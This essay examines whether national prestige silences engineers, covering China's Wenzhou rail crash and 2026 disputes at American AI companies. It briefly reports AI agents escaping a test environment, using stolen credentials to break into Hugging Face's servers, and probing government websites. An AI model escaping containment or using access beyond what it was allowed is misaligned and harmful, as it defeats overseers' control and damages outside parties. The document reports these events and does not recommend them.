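Liu Zhijun became China's railway minister in 2003 and promised "leapfrog development", meaning that China would catch up by skipping the slow stages other countries had gone through. People in the industry called him "Mad Liu", according to *End of the high-speed myth?*, an article by Lu, Shen and Zhu first published by the Chinese newspaper Southern Weekend. He oversaw 18,000 km of track construction in eight years, and by 2011 China had 8,358 km of high-speed lines in operation. The country invested 1.98 trillion yuan in railways between 2006 and 2010, 6.3 times as much as in the previous five years. During the financial crisis, railways also received 1.5 trillion of the government's 4 trillion yuan stimulus package.

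Liu also wanted to set records. He boasted that China had the fastest operating speeds and the longest network in the world. In December 2010 he rode in the driver's cab during a test in which a train reached 486 km/h. Lu and colleagues report that he is said to have ordered the driver to hold the maximum speed while a terrified foreign engineer pleaded with them to slow down. The account is second-hand and appeared after Liu's fall, when people had more reason to tell unflattering stories about him, but if true, it shows that someone did warn the minister directly.

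An earlier critic had used a patriotic argument. China had developed several high-speed trains of its own, but Liu's ministry dropped them and bought foreign technology, which Chinese factories then adapted. At the end of 2006 Jin Luzhong, a former official at the State Science and Technology Commission, formally complained that the ministry's leaders were blocking Chinese innovation and asked for a halt to further imports of high-speed trains. The next year Liu went ahead with trains based on foreign designs and presented them as Chinese brands. Jin's complaint was about industrial policy, not safety, but it shows that an insider could criticise Liu's programme while Liu was in office, at least through official channels and in support of Chinese technology.

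### Zhou Yimin's criticism

The government removed Liu in February 2011 for what it called severe violations of discipline, including alleged bribes connected with railway contracts (Library of Congress, 2011). Public doubts about safety followed almost at once. In *Safety concerns arise amidst China HSR scandal*, Vantuono cites an unnamed source with ties to the ministry who said the concrete beneath some lines was deficient.

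In June, Zhou Yimin criticised the ministry under his own name. He had been its deputy chief engineer and head of its science and technology department. According to Shine's *Train speed claims were false*, he told the 21st Century Business Herald that the foreign manufacturers' contracts gave a maximum operating speed of 300 km/h. Liu had promised that trains between Beijing and Shanghai would run steadily at 350 km/h. Zhou said they could hold that speed for only a few minutes at a time and that doing so used up the safety margin.

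Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so at the same rate of braking, a train travelling at 350 km/h needs about 36% more track to stop than one travelling at 300 km/h. The Independent reported that the ministry's chief engineer, He Huawu, dismissed Zhou's claims as "groundless" and called the trains "fast, comfortable and safe". But when the line opened on 30 June, its trains ran at a maximum of 300 km/h.

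Zhou went public four months after Liu lost his post as minister, which suggests that Zhou had been afraid of him. But newspapers may have refused to print such claims while Liu was in power, or Zhou may have raised the problem inside the ministry, where outsiders would not have heard about it. Publishing the warning also became easier once Liu was in disgrace, because criticising him no longer meant criticising the government, which had itself accused him of misconduct. The timing does not show when Zhou first had the concern.

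### How the signals failed at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The line detected trains with track circuits, which send a weak electric current through the rails of each section. A train's wheels connect the two rails and change the current, so the equipment registers the section as occupied. If the equipment breaks down, a fail-safe design should also treat the section as occupied, because an unnecessary stop is better than a collision.

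The equipment at Wenzhou South station did the opposite. Railway Gazette and Li, Tang and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, use the official report to reconstruct what happened:

1. At about 7:30 pm, lightning blew a fuse in the station's control equipment. The equipment kept using its last reading from before the fault, when the track had been empty, and left a signal green that should have turned red.
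2. A technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the false green one. The dispatcher sent the first train forward and told its driver to proceed by sight at under 20 km/h if he met red lights.
3. The lightning had also damaged a track circuit, and the first train's automatic protection system stopped it on the faulty section. The driver spent more than seven minutes trying to override the system. He called the dispatcher six times and the station called him three times, but none of the calls connected.
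4. The control centre's screen showed the section as clear, although the first train was standing on it. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains during the storm, let the second train proceed.
5. The first train finally moved into the next section, where the track circuit worked, and reappeared on the screen. Staff tried to warn the second driver, but less than a minute later his train hit the first one at 99 km/h.

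Li and colleagues write that the station operator knew the first train had failed three times to switch to driving by sight, but did not tell the dispatcher. They give three reasons: he did not properly understand his authority in an emergency, he was waiting for the dispatcher to ask, and he had only a weak sense of the danger. If he saw no danger, this was not safety silence. The ministry's confidence may have made him less alarmed, as Liu's team had told journalists more than once that Chinese high-speed trains would not collide.

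### What the inquiry found

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its report in late December, about three months later than expected. It blamed serious design flaws, poor management and a poor response to the equipment failure, and held 54 officials responsible.

In a summary of the report for the International Railway Journal, Han writes that the ministry allowed the control equipment into service before it had been sufficiently tested. The institute that developed the equipment had no formal team for the project and did not assess it comprehensively, and the state-owned signalling company that owned the institute failed to oversee the work. In *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System*, Cai and Wu (2013) add that the report found inadequate design documents, software that did not match its design, and fail-safe measures that the developers had not implemented correctly.

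The evidence that haste caused these failures is less direct. Railway Gazette says that the report discusses whether rapid construction contributed to the faults. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) says that the government admitted expanding the network too quickly. A company with plenty of time can still skip tests through carelessness, but a ministry in a hurry has less reason to insist on them. The ministry also ran and regulated the railways, so nobody outside it had the job of resisting its schedule.

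The accounts of the inquiry mostly describe missing tests, not engineers whose warnings managers ignored. If nobody tested the equipment with a blown fuse, perhaps nobody knew that it would leave a signal green. Zhou's criticism would not have revealed the fault either, because he worried about trains running faster than 300 km/h, and the second train was travelling at about a third of that speed. He and the inquiry both criticised the ministry's ambition, but the crash did not prove him right about speed.

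The report assigned the main responsibility to three men who were in no position to dispute it. Liu and his deputy chief engineer, Zhang Shuguang, had lost their posts before the crash, and the head of the signalling company, Ma Cheng, had died of a heart attack in August. Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, questioned whether this would satisfy the public. Blaming Liu was convenient for the government, but the ministry had approved the equipment while he was in charge.

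### Reporting restrictions and public anger

The authorities tried to control coverage from the beginning. Propaganda officials reportedly told news organisations not to send reporters to the scene or connect the crash with the development of high-speed rail. They preferred stories about generosity after the crash. Lawyers in Wenzhou received a notice telling them not to take the families' cases because the accident was a sensitive matter of social stability, though the local justice bureau later apologised for it.

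Before the crash, when trains on the new Beijing–Shanghai line began breaking down in July, passengers complained on social media as it happened, and the ministry eventually apologised in a single line, according to the China Media Project. People were much angrier after the crash. Many suspected a cover-up because workers had broken up and buried damaged carriages at the scene within two days, and even state media were sceptical.

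The burial may have been less sinister than it looked. A railway employee quoted in *为何受损车体被匆匆掩埋？* ("Why were the damaged carriages hastily buried?", 2011) said that workers had buried the carriages to make room for heavy equipment and had done the same after an accident in 2008. According to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011), the official report made a similar point about past practice and said that investigators had recovered all the evidence. The employee asked not to be named, even though he was defending the railway. Several sources for the Southern Weekend article also insisted on anonymity, five months after Liu's removal.

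The restrictions therefore worked only in part. The public was still angry, and the State Council's own report criticised the ministry for failing to release information in time, according to Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*. But passengers and journalists could see only wreckage and delays, not the design of the control equipment, so public anger could push the government to investigate but could not replace a warning from an engineer who had examined the fuse circuit.

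### Slower trains and a better record

On 10 August the State Council decided to slow down high-speed trains. The ministry cut the maximum for one class of train from 250 to 200 km/h, and the government suspended approval of new lines. Engineers modified the flawed controls on other lines that used them. Money was also a reason for slowing down, because the ministry was struggling with debts of about 2.1 trillion yuan and found it harder to borrow after the crash.

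Dong (2012), an MIT thesis, recommended a separate authority for train safety. In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry and split its work between one organisation that regulated the railways and another that ran them, although both still belonged to the state.

The network then grew to about 48,000 km by the end of 2024, more than five times its length at the time of the crash, without another collision like the one at Wenzhou. There was a fatal accident in 2022, when a train struck a landslide in Guizhou province and its driver died. Well over 95% of the network's service, measured by the length of line open each year, has come since Wenzhou. If the yearly risk per kilometre had stayed the same, a single collision would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of falling in the earlier period. This is only suggestive, because the calculation starts from a crash already known to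 have happened, and a new railway may become safer as its staff gain experience.

Trains returned to 350 km/h between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017, which shows that a celebrated national project can correct serious faults and remain celebrated. China could test its signalling properly without giving up its ambition to lead the world in high-speed rail. The return to 350 km/h does not show that Zhou was wrong, because the railway used newer trains designed for that speed.

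### Who could speak, and when

| Who spoke | Concern | When and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu Young-joon | Hwang's stem cell results were not credible | June 2005, at the height of Hwang's fame, by email to television producers | The university confirmed the fraud, but Ryu lost his job |
| Young scientists | Copied photographs and suspicious DNA tests | December 2005, anonymously on a public website | Other scientists could check their evidence |
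| Jin Luzhong | The ministry was blocking Chinese-designed trains | End of 2006, with Liu in office, by formal complaint | Liu continued to use foreign technology |
| Zhou Yimin | Trains would exceed the makers' maximum speed | June 2011, after Liu's removal, in the press | The ministry denied it, but the new line ran at 300 km/h |

South Korea's press could challenge Hwang while he was still a hero, although advertisers and viewers nearly stopped it. In China, a named insider questioned the railway's speeds in the press after the government had turned against the minister. This fits the idea that political control of the media delays warnings, but the cases differ in other ways. Strangers could examine Hwang's published evidence from home, but outsiders could not inspect the control equipment at Wenzhou South, so press freedom alone would not have given the public the information it needed.

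Both histories are also easy to tell because the truth came out. Hwang's team copied its photographs carelessly, and a more skilful fraud might have survived Ryu's accusation. The fault at Wenzhou became famous because lightning struck the equipment while two trains were approaching. After the crash, the railway recalled 54 trains from the Beijing–Shanghai line because of equipment failures. Somebody who built or tested them may have noticed the problem earlier and kept quiet, but because those trains had not killed anyone, there was no inquiry on the scale of Wenzhou's into who had known.

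## Testimony and reporting from American AI developers

In 2026 employees of American AI companies criticised their employers openly and often, while the US government was tying those companies more closely to the national interest. If fear of seeming disloyal keeps people quiet, we might have expected less criticism that year rather than more.

### How the companies gained national status

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, want to outpace Chinese AI companies, and the Trump administration is keen to win that race, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

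The government has also publicly backed the industry. On 19 September 2026, President Trump announced plans to create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar, and he promised not to hinder the industry's growth. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month and blamed his political opponents for public concern about AI. An engineer who reports a fault might now sound like those opponents as well as the foreign rival, and the Israeli experiments suggest that this would count against her.

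On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by 31 December.

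The accord could affect the engineer in two ways. The president has now vouched for her company's safety, so a public failure would embarrass him too. But an outside auditor would give her someone to talk to who has no stake in the release date.

Public pride is the weakest part of the companies' national status. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an October report for Axios, Curi (2026) describes a growing political backlash against AI. Crowds demonstrated in defence of Hwang Woo-suk, but it is hard to imagine Americans demonstrating for an AI company. These developers are symbols mainly to the government and to themselves, so they are an imperfect test of what happens when a whole country identifies with a company.

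### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had already faced consequences for refusing the government. It wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*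 (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Here the government did cite national security against an American company that had objected to its plans. But the objection came from the company's leaders, and it concerned how the government would use a working model. An Anthropic engineer who finds a fault is in a different position. Her executives have defied officials on principle, which might encourage her to report it, but they might also not want to give those officials another reason to call their product unreliable. No public evidence shows which effect is stronger.

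The dispute did prompt employees elsewhere to speak. The news site Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits hours after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his own deal with the Pentagon. They were siding with a commercial rival against their own employer's new contract. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal.

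### The 2024 agreements

Two years earlier, the main obstacle had been OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* covers the dispute over them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language after the news site Vox exposed the agreements.

Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, and they asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

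One of the organisers, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that the agreements may explain why the charges contained so little detail. Another possible reason is that the signatories were more worried about the industry's direction than about any particular incident.

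Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Lobbyists work with politicians, so a government's view of a company could reach its researchers through them. But lobbyists also protect a company's sales and reputation, and Kokotajlo did not mention the national interest.

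### Two emails about testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

Two employees had emailed OpenAI executives months before to say they were worried about the company's security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A Chinese summary of the article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), reports that the employees thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no further safeguards followed. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri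 responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

This is one of the better-documented warnings in the American record, because the newspaper reviewed the emails and did not have to rely on memory. The executives received the warning and overruled it, citing the release schedule. As with the shuttle inquiries, though, reporters looked for this warning after they knew which danger had materialised. We also don't know whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have caught the agents.

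Some staff may have stopped finding such behaviour alarming. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator's letter to Altman, repeats a remark that Time magazine attributed to an OpenAI employee: from outside, the escape felt like a big warning shot, but inside, "related incidents have been happening for a while." This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, but one anonymous remark can't show that it happened across the company.

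### The petition to pace the frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The total later reached 1,171.

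Most of the employees who signed the appeal were not defying their employers, and those whose chief executive had also signed took little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that both companies endorsed it from their official accounts.

The signatures from Meta are more informative because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the petition's approach on the same day. He argued that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk still signed, so senior people there were willing to disagree with their employer in public, at least about policy.

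The petition also suited patriotic employees because it describes the pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone and asks Washington to take the lead. Packer and Chasteen's loyal dissenters also responded to dangers to the whole group. One signatory at Anthropic, who described himself as a foreign national, called for restraint in terms that were hard to mistake for sympathy with a rival, writing that an American-backed effort was existential for "the liberties of the free world".

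The engineer's problem is harder to present this way. Someone can say that AI in general is moving too fast without accusing anyone or delaying anything, but reporting her test result would delay a particular model that her colleagues built.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a series of posts on X that day, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

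His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

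Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His warning was about what the pressure to race would do later. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to gain a voice. It is unclear from public accounts whether he had first raised the warning with managers, and so whether anyone had overruled him.

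His comments about China bear most directly on the effect of national rivalry. He told Mills that the company sometimes had "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. In a later Q&A on X, he said that Anthropic's leaders distrusted both the Chinese and the American governments too much to believe that negotiations could work. 凤凰网's *因"末日警告"走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents this alongside Amodei's reply to the general criticism. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology, which would also make a disaster more likely.

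Amodei's argument is serious because a careful developer that stops alone may hand its lead to a careless one. The report connects his remark with other AI companies, so "the wrong people" need not mean China. Accepting the argument lowers V in the model from the first section, so an engineer who accepts it might keep quiet even if she doesn't fear punishment. Coxon's testimony shows that people at Anthropic used rivalry to justify speed, but he did not say that anyone had used it to stop him from raising a concern.

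Companies were also still able to delay despite the race. Within a week of the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with it. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Coxon was not solely responsible for these events, since the companies were also disclosing that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites.

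### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, two days after the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the three former employees disagree about why.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, after the researchers had published an open letter, OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute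 over AI risks* (2026)). A developer whose agents have just used stolen credentials to break into another company has good reason to control who sees details of its systems.

The researchers deny that they did anything outside the mandates of their jobs. Each describes something different:

- Korbak was a contact for METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's agreement. He says the company told him that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details.
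- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had worked with executives and the board on a commitment, shared by several companies, to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By his account, OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

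Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the stated reasons for their firing are pretexts and fear that OpenAI may retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies this as well.

Neither account is proved. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, but outsiders cannot check its investigation. The researchers have an interest in defending their own version, and an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell the evaluator too much. Both accounts could be partly right if the three broke a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people it finds easier to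 work with. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material.

The timing of the firings has encouraged suspicion. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026), points out that OpenAI had just signed a promise to work with outside auditors when it fired people over their dealings with outside evaluators. At least one of the three writers helps AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. The investigation may also have begun before the accord. Three weeks earlier, Senator Blumenthal had cited a post from Korbak's account on X in his letter complaining that OpenAI's new model was harder to monitor. Nobody has shown a link between that citation and the dismissal, but colleagues who noticed it could still suspect one.

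The most direct claim in the 2026 record that staff are staying silent comes from the open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The writers had just left the company and presumably still had friends there, but they were also in a dispute with it, and no independent survey has tested their claim. If they are right, the fear would spread even if OpenAI's reasons were entirely sound, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell which conversations are still safe. This would particularly affect contact with evaluators, who might help a warning get past a reluctant manager.

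The dismissals did not end public criticism. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and published an essay in The Atlantic within days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that its inevitable failures were becoming more damaging as the technology improved. He also described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. Because he had already chosen to leave, OpenAI could not threaten his job, so his essay is weak evidence of how free the remaining employees felt to speak.

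### Why criticism grew

Curi's explanation is that the best researchers are very hard to replace. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies let these researchers argue freely about AI on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep such people.

Researchers and other employees seem to have influenced OpenAI. They say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to political pressure.

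Scarcity changes two terms in the model, C and h. The engineer at the national symbol kept quiet because the left side was 6 and C was 12. A star researcher might face the same 40% chance of damage but have so many other offers that the damage would cost only 10 months' pay instead of 30. C is then 4, so the researcher speaks. If executives are also afraid of losing the researcher, h rises too. But few employees have this kind of protection, and Curi notes that the October dismissals showed its limits.

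The danger had also become easier to see. After July, an employee who worried about escaping models could cite an example her own company had confirmed, rather than only an argument, and this raises p. Executives were describing the same risks in public, so mentioning them was less disloyal to the company. New whistleblower laws may also have helped.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, reported that by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

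The companies disputed that picture. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and some people who described the debates worked outside the companies, so the report doesn't show what share of employees agreed. It does show that many insiders were still willing to talk to a journalist seven weeks after the dismissals. They were less willing to give their names than Hubinger had been in September, but they were discussing confidential models, which would be reason enough for anonymity.

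National status may still have had a silencing effect. Suppose that 1,000 employees have a serious concern in one year and 2% of them go public, which produces 20 news stories. The next year the models are more dangerous, 5,000 employees are concerned, and only 1% go public, which produces 50 stories. The number of stories has more than doubled, although each concerned employee is half as likely to speak. To tell whether people at AI companies have become more or less outspoken, researchers would need to know how many had serious concerns.

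### Money, secrecy and the national interest

Most of the reasons that people gave in these disputes were commercial or contractual:

| Episode | Reason given | Who gave it | Did it concern the national interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff unable to say more in 2024 | Confidentiality agreements | The employees | No |
| Executives overruling the emails about testing | Keeping releases on schedule | The executives | No |
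| Pushing ahead at Anthropic | Fear of OpenAI and of China | Coxon | Partly, but as a reason for speed |
| Dismissal of three researchers | Mishandled information, or OpenAI's corporate interests | OpenAI, or Balesni | No |
| Designation of Anthropic | A security risk | The government | Yes, but against a company |

The release schedule is the hardest of these to classify. An executive who wants a model out on time may be thinking about China, a competitor in San Francisco or the next sales target, and might write the same email in each case. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of a security company, told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory more intent on beating competitors than on strengthening its own systems. Commercial rivalry could explain that without any competition from abroad.

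Stock-market listings were another source of pressure, because investors can punish bad news about safety as quickly as a government can. In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes a wave of departures as OpenAI reorganised its leadership ahead of its expected listing. The heads of ethics and of safety systems were among those who left, but the article attributes the changes mainly to business strategy and does not say that anyone left because of a warning.

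Some disputes had no plausible connection with national strength. In February an OpenAI researcher quit over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. The company also fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). If OpenAI did punish her for objecting, it did so over a consumer product that had no bearing on competition with China.

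In the public record of these disputes, no manager told an employee to keep quiet about a danger because speaking would hurt the country. The nearest thing is a complaint from a person close to the administration, who told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. An executive who hears that outspoken staff are damaging the company's standing with the government has a reason to restrain them, and could do it by enforcing ordinary rules more strictly without mentioning the nation, though nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

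The absence of such a case is evidence against the idea that managers routinely and openly use patriotism to silence people, since one of the many employees who talked to reporters would probably have mentioned it. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that engineers stay silent because they expect to be accused of being unpatriotic, since managers would then not need to say anything that could be leaked.

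### The people missing from the record

Almost everyone in this account spoke, so people who stayed silent are mostly missing from it. Coxon and Robinson had resigned, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni had lost their jobs before they published their letter. Those who criticised their companies under their own names while still working there were mostly senior, like Hubinger, or had signed a petition that their employers supported. The other employees spoke anonymously. Reporters look for conflict, so warnings that managers quietly heeded are missing too.

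The people who have not spoken out are also likely to differ from those on record. Curi describes an elite whom rival companies compete to hire. A contractor who labels test results, a junior engineer in her first job, or an immigrant whose visa depends on her employer has much less bargaining power. Someone with family in China would probably be among the least likely to contact a reporter.

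## Evidence about Chinese AI developers under state protection

Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic, criticise it in public and then go wherever he liked. Leading AI researchers in China have less freedom to leave, because companies and officials have reportedly restricted their foreign travel since 2025. Journalists have described these controls in some detail, but very little is known about what the researchers tell their managers.

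### How DeepSeek became a national symbol

Before January 2025, few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, a small AI company owned by a Chinese hedge fund. Its employees were mainly graduates and doctoral students, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 that January, and the model made many people question how much computing power a Chinese company needed to match American ones. In February its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping, and local governments began building DeepSeek's models into their own systems.

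The Information soon described DeepSeek as having "a status akin to national treasure". The phrase was the reporters' own, whereas Hwang Woo-suk's "Supreme Scientist" was an official title. But two of The Information's sources said the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is headquartered, was already screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

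DeepSeek also has a foreign rival that treats it as a threat. In October 2026 the US government banned federal agencies from using DeepSeek's models, which it said "present multiple threat vectors". *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this an overstretching of national security. *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (杨, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the Chinese government's objection. An engineer who reported a security flaw that month might have seemed to agree with Washington.

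National status has not exempted DeepSeek from official scrutiny. In September, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether the company and another developer, Moonshot AI, had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

### The travel controls in order

The controls began with one company's staff and later reached some researchers' families:

- **Early 2025.** DeepSeek's executives stopped some employees who develop its models from travelling abroad freely, according to three people who spoke to The Information. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that these employees had to hand in their passports. It was unclear how many people this affected, and whether the company or the state had ordered it.
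- **March 2026.** The authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while the American company Meta was trying to buy it. The Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC (2026) cites press reports of the ban.
- **May 2026.** Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that more private AI companies were asking their top researchers to surrender passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* explains that the formal justification was access to possible state or commercial secrets. Some employers presented the arrangement as company policy and others as government guidance.
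- **15 September 2026.** A regulation from the State Council took effect. Officials may now bar citizens from leaving if they break rules on importing or exporting technology and may thereby endanger China's industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit offences abroad that harm national security can face a ban of six months to three years after they return, according to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*.
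- **28 September 2026.** Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff, as the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) notes.

Only the regulation of 15 September is a published rule. The reports about passports and relatives rely on unnamed sources. News sites in several countries repeated the story about relatives, but they all relied on Bloomberg's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

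The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) explain in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not require everyone to get permission before going abroad. The approvals Bloomberg describes therefore seem to rest on something else, perhaps secrecy rules or private instructions to companies. The Next Web calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review, which would leave a researcher with no obvious way to challenge it.

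Readers of the regulation disagree about its reach. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans for certain violations of export-control and technology rules. CISTEC thinks the regulation also gives officials a clear legal basis for banning people who may endanger national security, even if they haven't broken a specific export rule. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

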